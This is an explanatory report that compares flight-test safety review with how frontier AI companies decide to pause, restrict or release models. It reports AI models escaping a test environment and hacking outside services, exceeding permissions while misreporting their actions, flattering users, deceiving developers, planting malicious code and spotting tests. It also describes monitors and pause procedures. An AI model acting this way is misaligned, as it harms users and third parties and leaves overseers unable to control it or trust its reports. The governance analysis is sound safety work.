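The closest thing to a common rulebook for civil flight testing is an FAA order, first issued in August 1997 as the *Aircraft Certification Service Flight Safety Program*. Tower traces the order to the 1996 crash of a Piper Pawnee, a crop duster, which killed an FAA flight test engineer during certification testing. But an audience member who had helped write the order recalled that the FAA was already drafting it while some people doubted it was needed, and that the accident "just proved the point".

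Revision C (October 2021) requires a documented risk assessment for every ground or flight test that the FAA authorizes for certification. The FAA bases the level of approval on the risk before any precautions, whereas Edwards uses the risk that remains after them.

| Risk before precautions | Who can approve the risk management plan |
|---|---|
| Low | The project pilot or project engineer |
| Medium | A safety officer, or another FAA test pilot or engineer who didn't help to write the plan |
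| High | A flight test manager who isn't flying the test |
| Avoid | Nobody, unless the team can reduce the risk |

Under this rule, a team can't get approval from someone more junior by being optimistic about its precautions. The last row also gives the FAA a rating for tests that nobody should fly, which the Edwards matrix lacks.

The order's requirements for sharing are much weaker. FAA crews must report every "safety significant event", which includes anything unexpected that could have become unsafe, but Revision C only "strongly encourages" companies to do the same. According to the audience member at Tower's talk, most companies authorized to do certification work on the FAA's behalf don't report.

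The FAA wants those reports because its crews join an aircraft after the company has flown it for months or years, and they may not know what has already gone wrong. In the draft of revision D that Tower presented in 2024, the FAA only encouraged companies to report. By the 2025 talk, which the Flight Test Safety Committee published, the draft required some companies to have a process for sharing reports relevant to certification flights. The requirement would cover companies doing certification work for the FAA and those with a risk process that the agency has accepted. Tower told them that the FAA did not want every report, and they would choose which ones were relevant.

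In return, the draft also lets a company with an accepted process hold its safety reviews without the FAA present, which makes them easier to schedule late in a program. To have its process accepted, the company would need a trained flight test safety officer and a way for employees to report problems without punishment. Speaking openly at workshops would also help it gain acceptance.

Tower's team started on revision D as soon as revision C came out in 2021, but the committee was still waiting for it in May 2026.

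### What came of the NTSB's recommendations

In October 2012, after the G650 crash, the NTSB issued two recommendations to Gulfstream, five to the FAA and three to the committee. It asked the FAA to tell other manufacturers about the accident and to work with the committee on guidance for flight testing. It asked Gulfstream to share what it learned from its new safety system. AOPA's *NTSB issues flight test safety recommendations* reports that the NTSB wanted replies within 90 days.

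The Flight Test Safety Committee's "initial response", *NTSB Recommendations A-12-59/A-12-60/A-12-61*, is dated November 25, 2014, about two years after the NTSB issued the recommendations. In it, the chairman writes that the committee had asked manufacturers for their best practices. The FAA had declined to co-author the request. The letter gives no reason, but the agency's name might have made the request look less voluntary.

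| What the NTSB asked the committee for | When the committee expected to finish | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on flight test operations | September 2015 | Published in February 2017 |
| Guidelines for flight test safety programs | September 2015 | Draft audit checklists existed by 2017; the final version was on hold in May 2026 |
| Encouragement to coordinate risky tests with airport rescue crews | March 2015 | Checklist published by February 2017 |

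The audit checklists are on hold because the committee wants to see revision D first. The NTSB had also asked the FAA for guidelines on safety programs, and the NTSB judged revision C an unacceptable response. Tower's team therefore added a chapter on safety programs to revision D. The chapter suggests, for example, that a company's safety policy might mention the right to vote no on a test. More than 13 years after the recommendations, part of the response still depended on revision D.

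The Flight Test Safety Committee's *Flight Test Operational Guidance* (2017) calls reading earlier lessons and similar hazard worksheets "non-negotiable". It also recommends having an independent safety officer who reports to upper management and can stop testing, letting anyone on the team call a halt without retribution, and stopping when results don't match predictions.

But manufacturers are free to ignore all of it, and NTSB recommendations aren't binding either. The FAA's order binds companies during certification testing, but it wouldn't have covered the G650 flight that crashed, which was a development test. The audience member at Tower's talk wanted FAA regulations to require companies to have a risk management process. He read the existing rule as requiring only emergency equipment.

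A newer FAA regulation, issued in April 2024, goes somewhat further. It requires companies that both design and manufacture aircraft to run a safety management system, a formal program for finding and controlling risks. A company that identifies a hazard must notify others who contribute to the safety of its products and could address the hazard. Tower didn't know whether they might include a competitor whose aircraft had the same problem.

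### Why companies hold back

Companies have to protect designs and test methods that they paid to develop. Their legal and media departments usually have to approve any talk an employee gives about an accident or a close call, and a few talks planned for the 2024 workshop weren't approved. Lawyers presumably also worry that a frank account of a mistake could help someone who is suing the company.

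The FAA tries to reassure companies by removing names from reports and refusing to pass proprietary data outside the agency. Under the draft of revision D, it would also ask a company's permission before sharing a report with anyone else. But few companies are testing a new large business jet at any one time, so engineers elsewhere could often guess who submitted a report. A company can disguise the aircraft by removing the speeds and angles, but another team may need those numbers.

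Requiring reports could also make them less candid. Tower explained in 2025 that the law protects safety reports from public records requests if companies submit them voluntarily and no regulation requires them. The 2024 regulation may require some of the same information, which could remove the protection. "We kind of shot ourselves in the foot," he said, and he was still working on the wording.

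A company that loses the protection may comply with a short report that reveals very little. If reporting is voluntary, the companies with the most to hide can stay silent. The draft's compromise is to require a process but let the company choose what is relevant. This may produce more reports without making them much less detailed, but it relies on the company to recognize which events matter, and Gulfstream wrongly thought it understood both of the G650's rolls.

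### Do teams use what others share?

There is some evidence that companies use shared guidance and report problems. At the 2025 workshop, a speaker from the aircraft manufacturer Cirrus described building the FAA order's risk process into the company's own safety system. A speaker from Textron Aviation said that his company informally tells its local FAA staff about problems. Good evidence that a shared worksheet prevented an accident is much harder to find because, as with successful safety reviews, accidents that don't happen are hard to count. When NASA announced the database, it claimed that many accidents could have been prevented if one had been widely available, but a database can help only if teams consult it.

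Huete gives an example from Edwards, where his office made a training video in the early 1990s about an engineer who notices an unstable engine reading and can't decide whether to speak up. He and a colleague presented the training to the test pilots' society in 1993. The X-31 crashed near the base in January 1995, and Huete believes the training could have prevented it. He is promoting his own program, and the video doesn't match the accident exactly, since the X-31 engineer did speak up and the test conductor hesitated. But the training also covered how leaders should listen, and a nearby team had not absorbed it.

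Accident lessons can also fail to reach people who don't think of themselves as flight testers. AIN's *Seven Urgent NTSB Actions Target Hawker Stall Tests* (2026) reports that, after recent accidents during stall tests of Hawker business jets, the NTSB asked a trade association to warn its members. The tests required more training and experience than a typical line pilot has. Test pilots have known this for decades, but business jet pilots have little reason to attend their workshops.

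The G650 case is harder to explain because Gulfstream had data from its own testing, in which a GIV had stalled near the ground. Neither competition nor classification restricted the company's access to that data, yet the G650 worksheet omitted the hazard.

Gulfstream's safety board probably also had outside help available when it met in October 2010. The shared database had been open for more than three years. One of the two sample worksheets in the FAA order is for a stall at low altitude, the hazard missing from Gulfstream's analysis. Tower said in 2025 that this sample had been there for "a decade or two", so it may have been in the order by 2010.

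The G650 team first estimated that the wing would stall 2 degrees earlier near the ground, the same difference found on the GIV. That number may have been part of what was learned on the GIV and passed on, but it was too small for the G650. A number is easy to pass from one program to the next, but people can lose track of how uncertain it was and what happened when it was wrong.

Someone needed to search Gulfstream's own records before the review, and the board needed to check that this was done. More sharing between companies would not have fixed the problem. A board can easily check for such a search by asking the team which earlier worksheets and accident reports it read, which hazards it left out, and why.

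## Who can stop a frontier AI model from being trained, used or released

Gulfstream's managers approved the G650's test flights, and the FAA couldn't make them slow the test program. Frontier AI companies have similar freedom. At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employees assess a new model's risks and executives decide whether to go ahead. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that US government review before a release is voluntary and that Europe has no pre-release check.

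A company can halt a model at three stages. It can stop training, which uses large amounts of computing power to build the model's abilities. It can stop its own staff from using the model, which they often run as an agent that writes and executes code by itself. Or it can refuse to release the model to customers. The companies' rules are most detailed about release, but a model can do damage before then.

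### OpenAI

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sets out its main safety rules in its *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025. Employees test models for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. They write one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports, judges the remaining risk and recommends whether the model is safe enough to release. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether to accept that risk and release the model.

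OpenAI's arrangement looks a lot like the one at Edwards, where a board advises and a commander gives the approval. But OpenAI's advisory group consists of the company's own leaders. Because the company pays them partly in equity, they would have trouble meeting the Air Force's standard of independence.

OpenAI's board of directors can reverse the chief executive's decision. Peters, in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*, reported in 2024 that the board's Safety and Security Committee would be able to delay launches. The committee gained firmer authority in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganized its business under a nonprofit foundation. Delaware's attorney general agreed not to oppose the change on terms that kept the committee at the foundation and let it halt a release even if the company's rules would permit it. The committee is more independent than the advisory group,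 although the foundation, which owned about a quarter of the business after the reorganization, also gains from the business's success.

Under OpenAI's rules, a model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release. Only a model with "Critical" capability, the top level, also needs them during development. A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets Californian and European law. It applies to released models, and to internal use "in some cases" where a model might get around human oversight.

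Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in late 2026. The Financial Times had reported that the company disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) reports the company's statement that the research leaders for each subject all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Both sides agree that different people now lead the work on different risks. A single reporting line could still bring their findings together, but Jain would have to notice when several moderate risks add up to a large one.

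### Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes Claude, started with a stronger promise. It committed to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. TIME reported that in the new version Anthropic promised a delay only if its leaders believed both that it led the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told the magazine that it made little sense to stop alone while competitors raced ahead. The version in force, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, dates from July 8 and still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

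Before the rewrite of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" made the final decisions. Employees could also report violations to the officer anonymously. In 2024, Anthropic appointed Kaplan as the officer. As a co-founder, he has a stake in the company's success.

The most independent people in Anthropic's system are the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic gave them more power over review in version 3.2, in April 2026. They can request an outside review of the company's risk reports, and they must approve the reviewers Anthropic chooses. The chair of an Edwards safety board has similar power over the board's membership. The trustees can also choose a majority of Anthropic's directors, but stopping a launch by replacing directors would be slow.

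### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's rules are in the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, published on April 17. If a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels, the team prepares a safety case, an argument with evidence that the severe risks are acceptably low. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a corporate governance body must approve the safety case before general release. The framework's previous version, from September 2025, extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could dangerously speed up AI research.

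Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) says that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. A separate AGI Futures Council includes senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the framework's new governance section "thin" and criticizes the reliance on internal judgment.

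| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses risk | Safety and research staff | Company staff, in risk reports | Company staff, in safety cases |
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Outside reviewers, for some reports | Reviewers of the safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a designate | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer, under the 2025 policy | Launch Review forum, for releases |
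| Who can overrule | The board and its safety committee | The board | Google's senior management, presumably |
| Does it cover training and internal use? | Training at the Critical level; internal use in some cases | Both, but without the original promise to pause | Some large-scale internal use |

The companies have published much less about who can resume work after a stop. None of them seems to have a public rule like the one at Edwards on who can lift a safety hold.

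### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows that the people who decide on a release can receive a warning and overrule it. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The update made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI published an account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on May 2.

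The company had combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change looked helpful by itself, but together they weakened the main signal that had limited flattery, probably because people tend to like answers that agree with them.

Before release, the model went through automated tests, safety checks and a trial with a small number of users. The automated results looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who try out a model by talking with it, thought its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone than about flattery. People at the company had discussed flattery as a hazard before, but no release test measured it, just as Gulfstream's worksheet had left out the stall.

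OpenAI then had to choose between the testers' impressions and the numbers. It chose the numbers, and later called this "the wrong call".

| Date (2025) | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| April 24–25 | Released the update |
| April 27 | Changed the model's standing instructions late at night to reduce the flattery |
| April 28 | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

The testers could report a hazard but couldn't stop the launch. The Preparedness Framework might not have helped them even if it had worked perfectly, since flattery isn't one of the dangers it tracks. The user trial was also a poor check for flattery, because it measured whether people liked the model, and flattery makes a model more likable.

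The rollback was quick by the standards of most industries, but the update had already reached the public. Flight test crews encounter new hazards before passengers do, whereas here users were the first to encounter the hazard on a large scale, and most didn't know anything had changed.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and user trials looked good. It also promised to test for flattery, give hands-on testing more weight and let some volunteers try models earlier.

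### Pausing training in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the models also hacked four other services, which OpenAI didn't name. The models were not yet on sale, so a review before release would have come too late.

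OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case what could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on the latest models it intended to release.

A second concern arose in August. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in an upcoming model, Astra. OpenAI therefore paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. The requirements applied even though the ability was unconfirmed, much as a suspected unexpected event is enough to put an Edwards test on hold.

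OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new procedure for stopping work. Automated monitors look for signs that a model is stealing data, breaking into systems or defeating safeguards. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging the activity. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the monitors page the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they "are expected to pause the activity".

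This gives people well below the chief executive the power to stop a run without having to prove that the danger is real. But up to an hour could pass between detection and the pause, and an AI agent can do a lot in that time. Demsher, who prefers "shall" on Edwards worksheets, would probably also object to the wording "expected to".

The procedure also closed a gap in OpenAI's monitoring. Before the Hugging Face incident, the company concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor some training runs in which models could use tools. Wider monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

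By November, OpenAI had faster controls. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), reports that work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet. For research workloads, a separate mechanism stops the model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but someone must first decide to give that order.

The largest training run stayed on hold until August 28. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it restarted after the company put new safety and security requirements in place. Neither this account nor the earlier one names the person who approved the restart or mentions an outside reviewer who had to agree. OpenAI showed that it could stop training for weeks, but it also set the conditions for resuming and judged whether it had met them.

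### The canceled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, after confirming that the model had reached the Critical level and limiting access to its most advanced hacking abilities. A successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that the company had called off the launch.

The new model was supposed to be better at working without human help. Jain said that it was more likely than its predecessor to go beyond what it had permission to do, and less honest about which actions it had taken. Those faults are especially dangerous together, because a person supervising the model may not find out that it has exceeded its instructions.

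This is good evidence that safety staff at OpenAI can influence a major launch. The company gave up a new product just before its annual developer conference because of the kind of behavioral fault that it had promised in 2025 would block a launch. But the case doesn't test the harder part of that promise, because GPT-6.1 Astra had poor test scores, whereas the evidence against the GPT-4o update was a few testers' unease.

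Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, agrees with the decision but objects to OpenAI being the one to make it. He cites a report on the older GPT-6 Astra that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had released the day before. In simulations, that model carried out unauthorized attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive software developers and put malicious code into shared projects.

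OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra four weeks earlier as its "most aligned model to date". In the company's own test, modeled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. The two results are compatible, since the tests were different and Astra often seemed aware that the institute's test was a simulation, but they show why a second examiner is useful. The institute could publish its findings, but Astra was already on the market.

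### What outsiders can compel

Most of the legal duties on AI companies are to publish, report or answer questions. These duties help reviewers and the public, but they don't by themselves stop a model from being trained or released.

| Who | What they can require | Can they stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| California, under SB 53 | A published safety framework, reports on new models and reports of serious incidents | No direct power |
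| European Commission | Information, access for evaluations and measures to reduce risk | Yes, within the EU |
| Attorneys general of Delaware and California | That OpenAI keep the commitments it made in its 2025 reorganization | Indirectly, through the foundation's safety committee |
| US and UK testing institutes | Nothing, since companies cooperate voluntarily | No |

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, mainly concerns catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, which outsiders would otherwise have little way to see. The law strengthens employees' power to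 raise a hazard by protecting those who report serious dangers.

SB 53 can also make a voluntary promise partly binding. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own published framework. A company that promised in its framework not to release a model above a certain risk level would break the law by releasing one. But the company writes the framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. A $1 million penalty is also small compared with the revenue from a leading model.

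The European Union has the strongest formal power. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also signed the Act's code of practice, which commits them to assess the most serious risks and report on them to the EU's AI Office.

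The Commission's power works more like a grounding order than a flight approval, because a company can launch a model without the Commission's permission, and the Commission needs to gather enough evidence before it can act. The power applies to models on the European market, so it probably couldn't stop a company from training a model in the United States or using it only there.

The attorneys general have special power over OpenAI because it began as a nonprofit, but they have also put pressure on other AI companies. In December 2025, dozens of them wrote to AI companies about chatbots that flatter users or reinforce their delusions, and asked for outside audits. The letter is not legally binding, but the attorneys general can sue under consumer protection laws.

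US federal review is harder to assess because, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports, the government hasn't published the details of its voluntary process. A company might find it awkward to ignore a serious warning from federal testers, but how awkward depends on what the testers tell the public and how much the company values the government's goodwill.

### Does internal authority work?

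The companies can argue that they know their models best and can act within minutes, while a regulator might take months. OpenAI's decisions in 2026 support this. It delayed its largest training run at what it called "great cost", and later canceled a launch, though no law required it to. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who does not automatically defend the company, called the training pause a positive sign.

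In August 2026, days before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic published a 186-page report and argued that its most capable models didn't need a pause if the company followed the safeguards in the report. That may be right, since a flight-test team that has fixed a hazard has no reason to stay on the ground. But Anthropic's staff both designed the safeguards and judged them sufficient, so the argument depends on how good the review was.

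Critics reply that even sincere executives will give in to competitive pressure when a rival is ahead. The companies' rules lend this some support. Anthropic weakened its promise to pause partly because competitors might not pause. OpenAI's 2025 update lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first publicly acknowledge the change and conclude that the overall risk won't meaningfully rise. At Edwards, a commander can't accept more risk on the grounds that another test center has done so.

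Both companies face commercial pressure. Axios reports that they were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Jackson notes that some users responded to OpenAI's delay by promising to switch to Anthropic. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the length of any pause would depend on "market pressures" and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment. He also thought that more of OpenAI's researchers would leave if the company didn't pause, so competition for staff can favor caution.

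The public record may make internal authority look stronger than it is, because a company has much more reason to announce that it canceled a launch than that it overruled a warning. OpenAI disclosed its testers' doubts about GPT-4o only after users had noticed the model's flattery, and those doubts would probably still be private if the flattery had been a little subtler.

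## What flight test review would require of frontier AI developers

In August 2026, OpenAI judged for itself whether it was ready to restart its largest training run, whereas Edwards would have required an independent review first. Researchers have proposed several ways to bring independent review into AI companies. Few of these proposals draw on flight testing, and most would not let the reviewers stop anything.

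### Proposals for reviewing AI developers

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a department that checks whether a company's precautions work. It would report to the board of directors, so a manager couldn't easily hide a bad finding. Banks often call such a department the third of three lines of defense. The staff who do the work manage its risks, risk and compliance specialists check on them, and the auditors check both groups.

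The auditors could examine the model, the systems around it or the way executives make decisions. Gomez and colleagues expect findings about a model to go out of date fastest, because people keep discovering ways around its safeguards. They also cite Schuett, an early advocate of internal audit, who warned in 2024 that real independence would be hard to preserve in fast-moving companies led by their founders.

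In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) prefer outside auditors with access to confidential records and staff. A basic audit would take a few weeks and rely heavily on the company's own statements. A more thorough one would take months and could establish whether the company had followed its rules for a particular release. Auditors would also check most or all of a company's safety case. Outside testers from the US and UK governments have already found problems that developers fixed before release.

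Executives can ignore an audit's conclusion. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), from the research group Apollo Research, proposes giving outsiders more power. A team of employees would test a new model and write a report, and an independent board, preferably of outside experts, would decide whether staff could use the model and, if so, who could use it and for what. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), most legal duties begin only when a company releases a model, so governments and the public see little of how its staff use it before then.

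Such a board would both review and approve, two powers that Edwards keeps separate. Like any body responsible only for preventing accidents, it might refuse approval too often.

Michael O'Connor, a former flight test engineer at Edwards, borrows most directly from flight test in *The Right Stuff for AI* (2023). He recommends starting tests where engineers trust their predictions most and moving outward in small steps. The results would set limits on where people may use the model and how it may behave, and software could enforce those limits or warn when the model exceeds them. The article covers how to test, but not who should approve or stop a test.

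Reviewers would also need a list of hazards. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) found that developers' safety frameworks described no structured way of finding hazards. Mylius tried STPA, a method used in aviation, on an AI agent working inside an AI developer.

### A hazard worksheet for internal access

Suppose a company wants a newly trained model to work as an agent across its internal systems, editing code, running experiments on the main computing cluster and reading staff documents. The entries below are invented, but most of the fields come from the Edwards worksheet. The last two rows add the people who approve the test and lift a hold.

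| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The model uses systems or data outside its assigned task |
| Cause 1 | Training rewarded the model for finishing tasks even when it got around a restriction |
| Cause 2 | The model's account has wider permissions than the team believes |
| Cause 3 | An outsider has hidden instructions in a file that the model reads |
| Effect | The model breaks into another organization's computers, or customer data leaves the company |
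| Precaution for cause 1 | The team shall widen access in five steps, starting with a copy of the code on machines with no network connection, and shall study the records of each step before the next |
| Precaution for cause 2 | Before each step, a security engineer shall log in with the model's account and try to reach forbidden systems |
| Precaution for cause 3 | Until step 5, the model shall read only files that the security team has checked |
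| Emergency action | The security engineer on duty shall cancel the model's credentials, stop every running copy and preserve the records |
| Approver | The chief executive, after reading the outside reviewers' advice and any dissent |
| Who may allow resumption | The safety committee of the board of directors, after outside reviewers have examined the cause |

The worksheet also needs stop criteria, each with a named person watching.

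| Stop if | Who watches |
|---|---|
| The model tries to reach a system that isn't on its list | An automatic monitor, which cuts off access at once, and the security engineer on duty |
| Records of the model's actions are missing for more than 10 seconds | The infrastructure engineer on duty |
| The model's account of its work contradicts the records | An engineer from another team, who checks a random sample every day |
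| The monitor blocks actions at more than twice the predicted rate | The engineer who made the prediction and a colleague from another team |

Anyone listed in the right-hand column could stop the work without asking permission. The criterion about false accounts is included because of models like GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI found to be less honest than its predecessor about its own actions.

The five steps are a form of envelope expansion. The Air Force Test Center's *Test Safety Review Policy* (2022) suggests building up in smaller steps when predictions are missing or doubtful. Here the team could add steps between the isolated copy and the live systems. The policy also treats criteria for stopping as more important than criteria for continuing.

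The number of tasks matters as much as the level of access. Suppose the model leaves its assigned task once in 10,000 tasks, and one in 10,000 of those breaches causes at least $2.5 million in damage, which Edwards would class as catastrophic. In a first step of 1,000 tasks, the chance of a catastrophe is 1,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 100,000, which would be MEDIUM on the Edwards matrix. At a million tasks a day, the same model would commit about 100 breaches a day, and the chance of at least one catastrophe in a month would be about 26 percent, which would be HIGH.

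The directors decide whether to resume the test because the chief executive approved it and may be impatient to continue. This is stricter than the Edwards rule, which lets the original approver lift a hold. The reviewers should also ask whether the team's explanation fits earlier incidents. At Gulfstream, the yaw damper seemed to explain the second roll but couldn't explain the first.

### Who could serve as a reviewer

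The Air Force's definition of a vested interest covers reputation and professional standing as well as money, so a strict reading rules out most of the people who know a frontier model best.

| Possible reviewer | Likely stake | Possible role |
|---|---|---|
| Employee with shares | A successful launch may raise their value | Witness |
| Employee without shares | Promotion and reputation may depend on the model | Witness |
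| Paid evaluation firm | A harsh report may cost it future work | Reviewer, if the company provides little of its income |
| Government tester | Usually no financial stake, but the agency may depend on the company's cooperation | Reviewer |
| Academic without company funding | Usually small | Reviewer |
| Rival's employee | A delay may help the rival | Neither |

Brundage and colleagues would be more lenient. They worry that excluding every expert with shares would leave too few auditors, so they would bar only lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company under review. Other members of the audit team would disclose theirs. Recent employees could do narrow technical work under a lead auditor.

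Under a stricter rule, the board could still draw on much of the expertise. The people who trained a model could answer the board's questions without rating the risk, as a project's pilot and engineers do at Edwards. However, the board would lose members who have built such a model and are more likely to notice when a colleague's answer avoids the question. Former employees could fill that gap, but many still own shares in private companies and can't easily sell them.

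Being paid by the companies they assess threatens AI evaluators' independence, as it does auditors'. Some accounting rules treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees. An AI evaluator may be unable to stay below that, because there are so few frontier companies. Before Enron collapsed, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Brundage and colleagues consider it urgent to move evaluators away from direct payment by the companies they assess. A common fund, financed by a levy on all developers, might pay them instead.

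Government reviewers avoid this conflict, but agencies struggle to match private salaries and may lack the knowledge to challenge a company. They can also delegate too much. Before two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people, the FAA had let Boeing certify 96 percent of the aircraft's parts itself, partly through Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the agency. In internal surveys, 39 percent of these employees reported undue pressure and 29 percent feared consequences for raising safety concerns.

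### Where the comparison with aircraft is weak

Engineers can predict much of an aircraft's behavior from physics, so if a wing is safe at 410 and 430 knots, it is probably safe at 420. An AI model, however, can handle two similar requests well and fail on one that seems to lie between them. O'Connor acknowledges that a model can give different outputs for the same input and so may misbehave even within tested limits. He doesn't know whether this is inherent in AI or reflects poor instruments and a lack of experience.

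Flight testers often work with poor predictions too, as the G650's early stall showed. AI developers have the advantage of being able to repeat a test thousands of times without risking a crew. After 30,000 independent tasks without a breach, a team could be 95 percent confident that the breach rate was below 1 in 10,000, provided the tests resembled real use. But repeating tests gives little information about situations that nobody thought to include.

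Unlike an aircraft, a model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Brundage and colleagues want auditors and companies to look for models that deliberately underperform. They would also bar companies from training on an auditor's private tests without permission. That rule would keep a model from learning the answers, but the model could still recognize that the situation is artificial.

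It is safer to rely on precautions that work even if the model misbehaves. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) describes such precautions for flight tests of a neural network that would control a Learjet or an F-16. The network would fly only in a small part of the aircraft's flight envelope, with a human safety pilot on board as the last safeguard. The list of permitted systems and the automatic cutoff on the invented worksheet have a similar purpose. But an engineer might be responsible for thousands of copies of a model, while a safety pilot watches one aircraft. A capable model may also find a flaw in the barrier, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026.

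A test pilot can usually break off and land. A company can likewise withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update, though this doesn't undo the harm already done. If the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), anyone can keep a copy. A stop call or hold would then have little effect, so all the protection has to come before release. Reviewers should therefore set a higher standard for publishing weights than for offering the same model as a service. Stolen weights can't be recalled either, and they can be stolen while the model is still in internal use.

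The hardest difference to address between flight testing and AI development is who bears the risk. A test crew usually knows the main risks and has agreed to take them, and a pilot who might die has a strong reason to speak up. An AI developer's staff may be safe while their model attacks a hospital's computers. A chief executive also lacks the authority over the public that a commander has over the crew whose risk he or she accepts. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) add in *Catastrophic Liability* that secrecy at AI labs makes it difficult to check safety claims or assign liability after harm occurs.

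This difference strengthens the case for outside approval. Flight testing already handles risks to the public separately, through range safety officers and FAA permits. *AI Behind Closed Doors* points to similar rules in other industries. An American company generally needs a permit from the Environmental Protection Agency to test a new pesticide before selling it, and has to submit safety data first. A government could require a comparable permit for the riskiest internal uses of AI and leave routine ones to the company's own reviewers.

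### Can competitors share what went wrong?

Flight testers from competing manufacturers share hazard worksheets and lessons from accidents, and O'Connor would like AI developers to do the same. He hopes the shared lessons would eventually become performance standards, perhaps maintained by a public-private group. A useful AI worksheet might describe how a model escaped from a test environment and which alarm failed. The writer would have to omit details that could help an attacker, just as aircraft companies remove their secrets.

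Antitrust law complicates this because it restricts agreements between competitors. In September 2026, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the suit is largely based on public statements made on September 12. That day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate in slowing down, and leaders of the other three companies said they agreed. The plaintiffs argue that this was an illegal deal that would make their subscriptions less valuable.

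According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own for safety, or to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Their complaint concerns an agreement about pace, which is quite different from a description of a failed alarm.

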